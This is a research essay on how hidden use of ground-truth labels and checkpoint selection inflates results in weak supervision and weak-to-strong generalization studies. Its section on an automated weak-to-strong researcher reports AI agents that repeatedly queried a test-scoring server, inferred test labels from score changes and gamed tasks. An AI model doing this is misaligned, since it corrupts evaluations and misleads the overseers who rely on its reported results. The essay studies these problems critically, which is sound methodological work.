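Every method beat the weak labels when models were selected using ground-truth labels. Selecting with weak labels almost eliminated the gains, and the selected models did no better than those with random hyperparameters. The comparison with random hyperparameters covers only plain fine-tuning, BOND and COSINE, because L2R and MLC need a validation set to run.

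For plain fine-tuning, the search covered only three similar learning rates and three lengths of warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises). Most of its benefit from ground-truth selection therefore probably came from choosing the checkpoint. That would also explain why weak labels helped so little. A late checkpoint that has learned the rules' mistakes can score higher on weak labels than a more accurate one, just as a model that copies the "refund" rule can.

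### When noisy labels can choose a checkpoint

Other experiments have found that validation labels containing errors can work well for early stopping. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) added artificial label errors to image datasets and stopped training according to accuracy on equally noisy validation labels. They report that this matched stopping by ground-truth labels in 93% of settings.

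Their theory explains why this can work. Suppose there are $c$ categories, and a share $\eta$ of labels changes at random to one of the other categories, each equally likely. If a model's true error rate is $E$, its error rate against the noisy labels will be

$$E_{\text{noisy}}=\eta+E\left(1-\frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\right).$$

As long as the bracket is positive, the model with the fewest true errors also has the fewest apparent errors. With ten categories and 40% noise, a true difference of one percentage point shrinks to an apparent 0.56 points. This makes differences harder to detect, but a large enough validation set will still rank the models correctly.

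Toner and Storkey prove that under any other kind of noise, this guarantee fails for some sets of models. In one test with uneven noise, choosing a decision tree's depth using noisy labels lowered accuracy by 18 points. Neural networks did much better under the same noise, which Toner and Storkey's theory doesn't explain.

The 93% is also a generous count, because it includes any setting in which the two methods' uncertainty ranges over three runs overlapped. By that criterion, an average of 53.9% on a set of handwritten characters counts as matching 75.1%, because the runs with noisy selection varied so much.

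Noisy early stopping failed in their experiments once a wrong label became more likely than the right one. Labelling rules can easily cause this on particular texts. When the "laughable" rule decides the vote on a fond review, for example, the label is always wrong.

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) compared random and rule-based errors in text classification, using noisy validation labels for early stopping throughout. On AGNews, the language model BERT lost only about 10% in accuracy when 70% of the training labels were randomly wrong. On Hausa news texts labeled by rules, it lost up to 35% although only half the labels were wrong. One rule assigned a text to the topic "Africa" if it mentioned an African country or capital.

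When training stopped, BERT's loss on the random errors was still high, which made them easy to spot. The rules' errors were much harder to tell from correct labels, which suggests that BERT had learned both at similar rates. So there is good reason to trust weak-label selection when errors are close to random, but little when they come from a few fixed rules.

### Training on the validation labels instead

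To find out how much ground truth weak supervision needs, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of validation labels from 5 to 50 per class (category) for the six classification datasets, and from 50 to 500 sentences for the two name-finding ones. In most cases a few were enough to beat the weak labels, and improvement levelled off at around 30 per class or 200 sentences. For AGNews, with four classes, that is 120 labels instead of 12,000. On IMDb, however, most methods kept improving as the validation set grew.

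This suggests that weak supervision needs far fewer ground-truth labels than the standard benchmark implies. But a user with 120 ground-truth labels could also train on them and ignore the rules. Zhu and colleagues tested this with ordinary fine-tuning and three methods that train only a small share of a model's parameters, including LoRA and adapters. They used one fixed set of hyperparameters per method, trained for 6,000 updates and reported the last checkpoint, so the comparison needed no extra validation labels.

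COSINE did better with fewer than five labels per class. With ten per class, LoRA beat it on three of the four text-classification datasets. On the two relation datasets, direct training caught up with COSINE at 10 to 20 labels per class. In named-entity recognition, it caught up with 50 labelled sentences on CoNLL-03 and 400 on OntoNotes. Those 400 equal only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences that COSINE trained on.

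The figure of ten per class makes direct training look slightly better than it is, because it relies on picking the best of four training methods by test score, which is a mild form of oracle selection. The best method differed between datasets, and a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose. On AGNews with 20 labels per class, for example, adapters beat COSINE, but COSINE still led LoRA by about 1%.

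Training directly on WRENCH's full validation sets beat every weakly supervised method in all but one case. There is similar evidence from weakly supervised object localisation, where a model learns to locate objects in images from labels that only name them. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) cites earlier evidence that training on the hand-drawn boxes in the validation set can outperform the basic weakly supervised methods.

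### Using the weak labels first

Weak and ground-truth labels can be used together. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on weak labels, used the ground-truth labels to select a checkpoint, and then continued training on those same ground-truth labels. This helped plain fine-tuning most, which then performed about as well as COSINE and L2R, or better, with far less computing time. The more sophisticated methods had mostly been compensating for errors that a few correct labels could fix directly.

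Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, later repeated these comparisons and got similar results. The next table gives their accuracy figures for five datasets. It omits the sixth, SemEval, because its validation set is too small to supply 50 labels per class. In each row, all three approaches use the same number of ground-truth labels.

| Dataset | Ground-truth labels per class | Train on ground truth only | Train on weak labels, select by ground truth | Train on weak labels, then ground truth |
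|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 5 | 76.9% | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| AGNews | 50 | 87.5% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| IMDb | 5 | 63.0% | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| IMDb | 50 | 86.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 5 | 76.7% | 84.3% | 91.5% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 50 | 94.7% | 86.8% | 94.3% |
| TREC (question types) | 5 | 60.3% | 66.2% | 81.5% |
| TREC (question types) | 50 | 91.1% | 67.8% | 91.0% |
| ChemProt (chemical relations) | 5 | 42.0% | 51.8% | 57.3% |
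| ChemProt (chemical relations) | 50 | 70.7% | 58.3% | 73.7% |

Weak labels are clearly useful when there are only five ground-truth labels per class. With 50 per class, starting from weak labels adds at most three points, and using the ground truth only for model selection is the worst option on every dataset. Zhu and colleagues found that with 50 labels per class, or 500 sentences, starting from weak labels added less than 1% on six of their own eight datasets.

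To see why continued training helps, they varied the share of ground-truth examples on which the weak label was already correct. Accuracy fell substantially when this share exceeded 70%, and the best share was around 50%. Most of the benefit seems to come from examples that contradict the rules, since the model can learn from them where the rules go wrong. Even when the weak label was wrong on every ground-truth example, results were decent on most datasets, though not on TREC.

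It would be hard to exploit this without labeling more examples. On AGNews the weak labels are about 81% accurate, so they will be wrong on about 19% of a random sample. To get 50 examples of which half contradict the rules, a user would have to label about 130 and set the rest aside. All 130 count as labels she has used, and she would probably do better to train on all of them.

### Harder tasks and better rules

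Zhu and colleagues caution that their weak labels came mostly from simple rules and that their datasets were in English, which has strong pretrained models. Training on a few ground-truth labels may work less well in other languages, they note. They add that someone who knows roughly what share of the weak labels is wrong might be able to set some hyperparameters without a validation set.

Zhang and colleagues accept the results on the old datasets but object that those datasets are too easy. On four of six, they found that training on ground truth alone matched weak supervision with fewer than 200 labels. They built a benchmark called BoxWRENCH from tasks with more classes, more uneven classes or specialist content. The tasks include sorting customers' questions to a bank (Banking77), product reviews by product category (Amazon31) and requests to a voice assistant (MASSIVE18), and finding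 unfair clauses in terms of service (Claude9). They conclude that training on ground truth often needs more than 1,000 labels to match weak supervision.

| Dataset | Ground-truth labels | Average per class | Ground truth only | Weak labels, then ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 250 | 3 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| Banking77 | 500 | 6 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 13 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
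| Amazon31 | 363 | 12 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Amazon31 | 1,451 | 47 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| MASSIVE18 | 127 | 7 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| MASSIVE18 | 1,016 | 56 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| Claude9 | 100 | 11 | 25.3 | 48.3 |
| Claude9 | 200 | 22 | 34.7 | 58.2 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for Claude9, which are F1 scores averaged over the classes. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that class. The average gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

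Much of the disagreement comes from the units. Zhu and colleagues count labels per class, while Zhang and colleagues count them in total. On Banking77, a thousand labels come to only 13 per class. By about 50 labels per class, the advantage of starting from weak labels shrinks to 0.7 points on Amazon31 and disappears on MASSIVE18, which is roughly consistent with the 2023 study. The total number still matters to the person doing the labelling. Fifty labels for each of 77 classes is 3,850, so weak supervision can save far more work on Banking77 than on a task with two classes.

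Claude9 is different because over 90% of its sentences belong to one class. A random sample of 200 sentences would include fewer than 20 unfair clauses, spread over eight types. Rules can be used to search thousands of unlabelled sentences for those rare clauses, so Claude9 is perhaps the benchmark's strongest case for weak supervision. Ordinary accuracy is about 91% with or without the weak labels, so it doesn't show the benefit.

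BoxWRENCH has a hidden validation set. Zhang and colleagues studied 250 labelled training examples before writing the Amazon31 rules, and say earlier researchers developed the rules for Banking77 and MASSIVE18 in the same way. Their comparison leaves these examples out of its label counts. On Banking77, weak supervision scored 75.2% with 250 counted labels, or 500 including the development examples. Training on 500 ground-truth labels without weak supervision also scored 75.2%.

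The rules may still be worth writing, because a user could then also train on the development examples. If reusing them worked as well as adding 250 new labels, the user would reach about 82% with the same 500 labels, but nobody tested this. The Claude9 result is safer because its rules drew on only 24 labelled examples. Weak supervision there used 124 ground-truth labels in all and beat direct training on 200.

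Better rules help too. On ChemProt, Zhang and colleagues found that a rule looking for "not" also matched words such as "notable". They fixed errors like this and made some rules check how close certain words were to the chemical and the protein. These changes raised the weak labels' accuracy on the texts they covered from 55% to 63%, and direct training then needed about 1,600 labels to catch up on F1, instead of about 800. In accuracy, though, the two approaches were already within half a point of each other at 803 labels.

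Rules can also be reused in ways that labels can't. The researchers machine-translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English and applied their existing English rules to them. Training directly on labels took over 1,000 labels to match the result. The test requests were translations of one another, so requests from real users in different countries might be harder to cover with one set of rules.

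Neither side measured how long rules take to write. Banking77 has 209 rules, and a law student wrote the rules for Claude9. Zhu and colleagues argue that experts who can turn their knowledge into code are scarce, and that labelling examples may be quicker. They are probably right for a task with two classes, but this is much less clear for one with 77.

BoxWRENCH also does not change the three-way selection result. Zhang and colleagues used ground-truth labels for early stopping whenever they trained on weak ones, so their experiments show that weak labels can help when added to a modest set of correct labels, but not that weak supervision works without any correct labels.

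### Weak labels from language models

Many users now ask a language model to label their texts instead of writing rules. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa on labels from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and compared the results with training on ground-truth labels.

| Task | Ground-truth labels | Labels from the 3-billion model | Labels from the 7-billion model |
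|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

On film reviews, the model's labels were nearly as good as ground truth and far better than WRENCH's five rules. On harder tasks, the gap from ground truth was large, and errors were concentrated in the rarer classes. Classifiers trained on the model's labels were also less stable. Across five training runs on the manifestos, 82% of predictions stayed the same with ground-truth labels, but only 30% did with labels from the larger model.

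Lu and Smith split a classifier's error into the distance between the true labels and the language model's labels, and the distance between the language model's labels and what the classifier learns. Extra examples reduce only the second distance, and accuracy levelled off earlier than it did with true labels.

Labelling each text several times with different examples in the prompt, then replacing the labels that changed with ground-truth ones, did help. It raised accuracy on the manifestos to 81.6%. But the training set then includes ground-truth labels again, and these should count towards the label budget.

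The study used small labelling models, and Lu and Smith expect the problem to become less relevant as models improve. They also compared equal numbers of ground-truth and language-model labels, so their results don't show whether 50 ground-truth labels would beat 5,000 from a language model. Zhu and colleagues made that comparison for labels from rules.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) reports a more favourable result in matching text to accounting regulations. Training part of the system on 4,930 pairs approved unanimously by three language models gave results similar to training on 1,616 pairs approved by people. For one version of the system, the model-approved pairs did slightly worse on familiar regulations (4.7 against 6.2) and better on new ones (40 against 36). There were only 25 new regulations, so the four-point difference amounts to one regulation. The paper takes the overlapping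 confidence intervals as support for using the cheaper labels, but with so few cases the intervals could overlap even if the difference were substantial.

Language models can also write the rules. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write keyword rules for their tasks. On Banking77, its rules covered 98% of questions and were right on 62% of those, while the human-written rules covered 58% and were right on 81%. GPT-4o's rules labelled more questions correctly, but also many more incorrectly. On Claude9, its rules were right only 15% of the time.

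Users can't tell which of these situations they are in without checking some labels. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), two people independently checked 276 posts for one labelling task and 250 for another. The quality of the language model's labels differed substantially between the two tasks, even though both involved mental health and posts from the same social network.

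## Ground-truth labels in weak-to-strong experiments

In weak-to-strong training, the model that learns is more capable than the one that labels, which reverses Lu and Smith's arrangement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It simulates situations without ground-truth labels, but the researchers need some of those labels to run the experiment.

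### Three training runs and one score

Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on the first half with ground-truth labels. The supervisor then labelled the second half, giving a probability for each answer, and they trained a larger model, the student, on those weak labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on ground-truth labels to estimate how well the student could have done with perfect supervision. They call this copy's performance the strong ceiling.

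The models all shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. GPT-4, the largest, took roughly ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

Their main score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

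$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 (or 100%) means it matched the ceiling.

One of their smaller experiments gives exact figures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that got 56.6% of test photographs right. The student used a much better network called DINO ViT-B/8, which had learned from images without labels. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with ground-truth labels, so

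$$\text{PGR}=\frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6}=\frac{7.6}{18.3}=41.5\%.$$

The student that used DINO ResNet50, a less capable network, reached only 60.7% accuracy, but its PGR was higher, at about 58%, because its ceiling was also lower, at 63.7%. A higher PGR therefore doesn't always mean a more accurate student.

A small gain in accuracy also raises PGR more when the supervisor and the ceiling are close together, so a modest advantage from selection can look impressive. One extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 5 points of PGR for the better network and 14 for the other. A badly trained ceiling raises PGR too, even if the student is unchanged.

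PGR is meaningless if the supervisor scores above the ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), this happened on two of four datasets when Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) argues that PGR uses the wrong baseline. It says a student should also have to beat the same strong model without any weak supervision, since otherwise the weak labels may have added nothing. Burns and colleagues did make this comparison for chess and seven language tasks, although the paper says they didn't. On chess, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so PGR can be positive even when the weak labels do harm.

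### What the researchers tuned on ground truth

The ground-truth labels used to train the supervisor stand in for what human supervisors would know. It is reasonable to leave them out of the student's label count, because the experiment tests what happens when a supervisor with limited knowledge labels new examples. The labels used to train the ceiling model serve only to measure the result.

However, the ceiling can affect the student indirectly. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) tuned the ceiling's hyperparameters on a validation set for its text-generation tasks, then used matching settings for the student because ground truth wouldn't be available there. This avoids tuning the student directly, but its settings still depend on ground-truth labels. They may also suit the student poorly, because a model trained on correct labels can safely train for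 longer than one trained on weak labels.

Burns and colleagues tuned their methods' hyperparameters on eight of the 22 language datasets and only on smaller models. They acknowledge that they compared student models with ground truth many times while developing methods, but say they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout. Tuning on eight datasets would leave 14, or nearly two-thirds, so they may have looked at a few more datasets during development than they tuned on.

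These precautions make the GPT-4 results on language tasks more trustworthy than if the method had been tuned directly on them. The protection is partial because the published medians combine all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning. Burns and colleagues also plot each dataset separately and identify those eight, so readers can check whether the others look worse. Chess and reward modelling had a held-out model but no held-out dataset.

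The best-known method in the paper, the auxiliary confidence loss, shows how small pieces of ground truth can get into a method. If $f$ is the student's prediction and $f_w$ the weak label, the loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\text{CE}(f,\hat f_t),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for putting probability on the wrong answer. The term $\hat f_t$ is the student's own prediction turned into a firm yes or no, so the second part rewards the student for trusting its own judgement, even against the supervisor. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero during the first fifth of training.

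The threshold $t$ always turns half of the predictions in a batch into "yes". This suits the datasets because the researchers used ground-truth labels to make the two answers about equally common. They report that the balancing made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few. For unbalanced tasks, they recommend estimating the proportion of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions, which needs no ground truth but will be less exact.

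The final value of $\alpha$ was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. If "largest" includes models smaller than GPT-4, the researchers could have chosen 0.75 using those models. If it means only GPT-4, it is hard to see how they chose a separate value for a model they had held out.

The choice of methods also depended on ground truth. Burns and colleagues list many ideas that gave little or no improvement, including stronger weight decay, averaging the model's parameters, LoRA, and having the student rephrase the inputs. They could only tell that these ideas had failed by scoring the students. The methods that did help varied by task:

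- The confidence loss worked well on language tasks when the student was much larger than the supervisor, but slightly hurt smaller students.
- Bootstrapping, which passes labels up through models of increasing size, worked on chess but not on reward modelling.
- Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, helped on reward modelling.

The paper's summary chart shows the best method for each kind of task. This is a form of oracle selection, because someone without ground-truth labels wouldn't know which method to use. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and present the methods as evidence that progress is possible, rather than as recommendations.

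The student's pretraining data may also have contained some correct answers. GPT-4's pretraining text very probably included science questions like those in one of the test datasets. The image experiment with AlexNet doesn't have this problem, because the DINO networks were pretrained without category labels.

### The value of choosing the right checkpoint

Student models tend to learn the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later, as they do with labels from rules. The researchers handled this differently for each kind of task.

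| Task | Passes over the training data | Checkpoint used |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Up to 2 | Chosen by accuracy on held-out weak labels |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | Last |
| Reward modelling | 1 | Last |

None of these rules uses ground truth to choose a checkpoint, although the number of passes may reflect what worked during development. To measure the accuracy lost by using these rules, Burns and colleagues also found the checkpoint with the best accuracy on ground-truth test labels. They call this "cheating" and say it isn't a valid method.

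| Students | Ground-truth stopping compared with | Gain in PGR (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | End of training | About 5 |
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 |
| Language tasks | Stopping on weak labels | 10 |
| Language tasks, large capability gap, ordinary loss | Stopping on weak labels | 15 |
| Language tasks, large capability gap, confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | About 5 |

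Across all the language tasks, early stopping on weak labels gained only about 5 of the 15 points of PGR available from choosing a good checkpoint. The other 10 or so required ground-truth labels. In the AlexNet example, 10 points of PGR would be less than two points of accuracy.

The last two rows show that the choice of checkpoint also matters less with the confidence loss, by about two-thirds when the student is much more capable than its supervisor. This seems more useful than a slightly better stopping rule, because a user who can't identify the best checkpoint needs a method that works without it.

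The researchers note in a footnote that the figures are probably slightly too high, because they chose and scored the best checkpoint on the same test labels. Even so, an effect of 10 or 15 points is large enough to distort comparisons between methods. On reward modelling, ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap, and extra training on conversations added 10 to 20 points. The extra training and ground-truth stopping together brought PGR to 30–40%. Quoting this combined figure as an ordinary result would considerably overstate what a user could get.

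The confidence loss's main result is an increase in median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It doesn't have this problem, because early stopping for those students used weak labels. The gain is also far larger than any of the early-stopping effects.

Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error while keeping the weak labels' accuracy the same. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, students picked up the errors much faster. So the 2023 figures might not hold for other kinds of error. Human mistakes could be easier for a capable model to imitate than a small model's mistakes, in which case choosing a good checkpoint would matter more.

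### Later work on overtraining

Later theory helps explain why students get worse. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a simple supervisor that can recognise only easy clues and a student that can also learn hard ones. When an example contains both, the supervisor labels it correctly because of the easy clue, and the student can learn the hard clue from it. Once the student fits the correct labels well, those labels have little further effect on training. The wrong labels then have more influence and can undo what the student has learned.

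In their simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student did no better than the supervisor. With 2,000, it beat the supervisor even after fitting all the weak labels. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse. They report that in such cases accuracy often falls to about the supervisor's level or below.

Stopping training at the right time may therefore matter more as weak labels become more plentiful. This is a drawback because the main attraction of weak labels is that they are cheap to collect. A test on altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. The student's lead over its supervisor fell from 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples to 0.7 with 2,500. But this is weak evidence, because the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4.0 points across five runs.

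*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by deriving bounds on the student's error, and advises against training too much on weak labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tries to reduce the problem on reasoning tasks by improving both the training labels and the training questions. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), weakly supervised students still generally fall short of models trained on ground truth. None of this work repeats the 2023 comparison between the two stopping rules on current models, so the 10-point figure has no direct update.

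### EleutherAI's weak-label validation

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested weak-to-strong training with openly available models. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The team divided each dataset into four parts:

- ground-truth labels to train the supervisor
- weak labels to train the student
- weak labels to choose the student's checkpoint
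- ground-truth labels to test all the models

This is essentially the stopping rule Burns and colleagues used for their language tasks, with a separate set of examples for it. The team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example.

On four of the 25 datasets, every model was almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21. This is notably better than what Zhu and colleagues found with labels that came from rules, where selection by weak labels almost eliminated the gains. It shows that a student can beat its supervisor without ground truth guiding the choice of checkpoint, but the team didn't report how much better the students would have been with ground-truth stopping.

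The team tried to improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training by retraining students on their own improved labels, trying other losses, and using simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to correct or remove doubtful labels. None of these methods helped consistently. The team also compared different settings for the classifiers by their ground-truth scores, and none was clearly better. This comparison may have given the classifiers an unfair advantage, but they still didn't help consistently.

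The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two losses were equally good, 16 or more wins would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But a test of the average difference gave a p-value of 0.135, which is weak evidence, probably because the confidence loss won by small margins and lost by larger ones. The team notes that Burns and colleagues also found little effect at roughly this model size, so the result doesn't contradict their large gain with GPT-4.

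EleutherAI concludes that results vary too much between tasks and model sizes to assume a student has learned the right thing. To check, people supervising a more capable system would need something like a validation set whose labels are more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### An automated researcher with unlimited scoring

A more recent experiment used ground truth much more heavily during development. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to invent weak-to-strong methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. They could write code, train models and share findings with each other. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base the student, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

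The researchers removed all training and test labels from the agents' sandboxes (isolated computing environments). To evaluate a method, an agent sent its predictions for the test examples to a separate server, which returned the PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked, and they could learn something about the labels from every score.

The agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and had reached no higher than 0.23.

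Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many different random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation of models. Agents also inferred some individual test labels from changes in the score. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With any more practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

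Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary published in April 2026, says the company detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. Its examples are shortcuts on mathematics and coding, such as running a program to see whether it works instead of predicting whether it will. It doesn't say how the company treated repeated seed picking, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary model selection.

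### How much of the 0.97 is selection

Luck in choosing the best submission probably explains only a small part of the result. Suppose that the ceiling is 20 percentage points more accurate than the supervisor, the test set has 2,000 examples, and the agents submit 1,000 equally good models. If, for each pair of models, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the examples, the highest-scoring model would beat the average by about 1.6 points through luck. That would add 0.08 to PGR, compared with the agents' lead of 0.74 over the human-tuned baseline.

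The calculation assumes that the agents didn't use earlier scores to design later submissions, but they clearly did. An agent that works out test labels can add far more to its score than luck would, so 0.08 isn't an upper limit. A final test on chat examples that the server had never scored would have directly measured how much the scores were inflated.

Oracle selection probably accounts for much more of the result. The agents used ground-truth scores to decide which ideas to pursue, which components to keep and probably which settings to use. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. Anyone could follow this recipe without ground-truth labels, but would need them to find out that it works better than the alternatives.

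The human researchers' methods also received less tuning than the agents' methods. Two people tuned four known methods for a week, while nine agents could invent new ones, run experiments around the clock and learn from each other's scores. Because the agents' search was much larger, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 doesn't show how much better their ideas would be with equal tuning.

Wen and colleagues give several reasons to think the agents' ideas are real. The agents ran many ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) and usually dropped the parts that didn't help. The methods' complexity rose at first but levelled off while PGR kept improving, so the later gains didn't come from added complexity. Most of the methods were also simple enough for the researchers to understand. These are good reasons to doubt that the agents just found lucky settings, but the ablations may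 well have relied on the same test scores.

The range of successful methods is further evidence. The write-up describes five that work in quite different ways, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One favours examples whose weak labels fit the student's internal representation of the text, while another estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example. If the 0.23 baseline was reasonably well tuned, luck is unlikely to explain why all five beat it by so much.

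The strongest evidence comes from tests on other tasks. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They kept the methods' components the same but allowed new hyperparameters.

| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Another high-scoring method | 0.75 | Below zero |

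The best method's result on coding was still about twice that of the best human-tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues think the other method failed there because it relies on the student's predictions before training, which are much worse on code than on mathematics.

These results are good evidence that the best method does more than fit the chat test set. But if the researchers chose the new hyperparameters by PGR, the transfer scores also depend on ground-truth labels for mathematics and coding. Testing the method with its original hyperparameters would have better shown what a user without such labels could expect.

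The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model, but the improvement was only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to the main write-up, this was the method that estimates the supervisor's errors, which had scored 0.78 on the original task. Anthropic's summary nevertheless calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the best method failed to transfer. The researchers apparently haven't tested the 0.97 method on a production model.

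Wen and colleagues suspect that the trial failed because they measured the model's preferences crudely, by asking it to choose between two answers with a single letter. That is plausible, but they didn't try the alternatives they suggest. They also accept another explanation, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), applied stricter checks to agents searching for training methods to correct ten kinds of unwanted model behaviour. The gains held up on a benchmark the agents hadn't used for development, in an open-ended audit with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. These results make it more likely that automated researchers can find methods that work beyond the scores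 they optimise. They don't show how much of the 0.97 came from selection, because the agents weren't working on weak-to-strong training.

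## Which of the earlier lessons apply to weak-to-strong and scalable-oversight research

The 2018, 2021 and 2023 critiques each ended with advice on reporting. Oliver and colleagues asked researchers to give every method the same network, tune the supervised baseline well and avoid heavy tuning on an unrealistically large validation set. Perez and colleagues asked them to list every prompt and hyperparameter they considered, count validation examples, and say how many times they scored a model on the test set, ideally once. Zhu and colleagues asked them to report how much a weakly supervised method relies on ground-truth labels and how many such labels direct training would need to match it.

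All three papers address users who have few labels because labels cost money, but who could still buy 50. Someone supervising a system more capable than any person may be unable to get a correct label at any price. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of code, which people couldn't reliably check for safety. The advice to count labels honestly still holds in that situation, but the advice about making better use of them may not, because there may be no correct labels to use.

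Many tasks fall in between. Specialists may be able to check a long proof given months, and a forecast about next year can be checked next year. Researchers therefore need to say which situation their experiment represents so that readers can judge whether it uses ground truth fairly.

### Counting labels and scores

The advice to count every ground-truth label applies here unchanged, and ignoring it has worse consequences. If a method needs 200 of these labels to choose a checkpoint and its intended users have none, they can't use it as described, even though 200 is few compared with the thousands in a benchmark.

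Researchers running weak-to-strong experiments should count three groups of labels separately: those that train the supervisor, those that train the ceiling model or score the student, and any others that influenced the student's settings or the method's design. Only the third group is a hidden validation set.

A count of labels can still miss a lot of the information that researchers, or AI agents working for them, gain about the labels by scoring thousands of models on the same test set. If the test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions, an exact score gives the number of correct answers, from 0 to 2,000, which is at most about 11 bits of information. The labels themselves contain at most 2,000 bits, so fewer than 200 scores could in theory carry as much information as all the labels. Nobody would extract it that efficiently, but changing a single answer and checking whether the score rises is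 an easy way to get one label per submission.

The report should therefore also include the number of scores, as Perez and colleagues recommended for test evaluations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) limited each algorithm to 20 scores from the test domain, one for each choice of hyperparameters, and didn't allow early stopping on those scores. It also mentions adding random noise to each reported accuracy, a technique from privacy research that lets researchers reuse a validation set more safely. A scoring server for automated researchers could both limit the number of scores and add noise to them.

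### Tuning the baseline and the ceiling

Naive weak-to-strong training, which fits the weak labels with an ordinary loss, is the baseline that needs as much tuning as the new method. If a researcher tries 16 settings of the new method and only one of naive training, the 3.4-point lead from the earlier illustration of unequal tuning would equal 19 points of performance gap recovered (PGR) when divided by the 18.3-point gap in the AlexNet experiment.

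Research on domain generalisation shows that a well-tuned simple baseline can change conclusions about specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets, trying 20 random settings for each. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best specialised algorithm 67.2%. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects, ordinary training reached 67.5%, against 65.5% for the best published method they list. They credit a larger network and stronger image alterations as well as careful tuning, so tuning alone may not explain the Office-Home result.

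They also repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting parameters and data splits, so their error bars include the variation that comes from searching for settings. Weak-to-strong papers that only rerun the winning setting with different random seeds leave this variation out.

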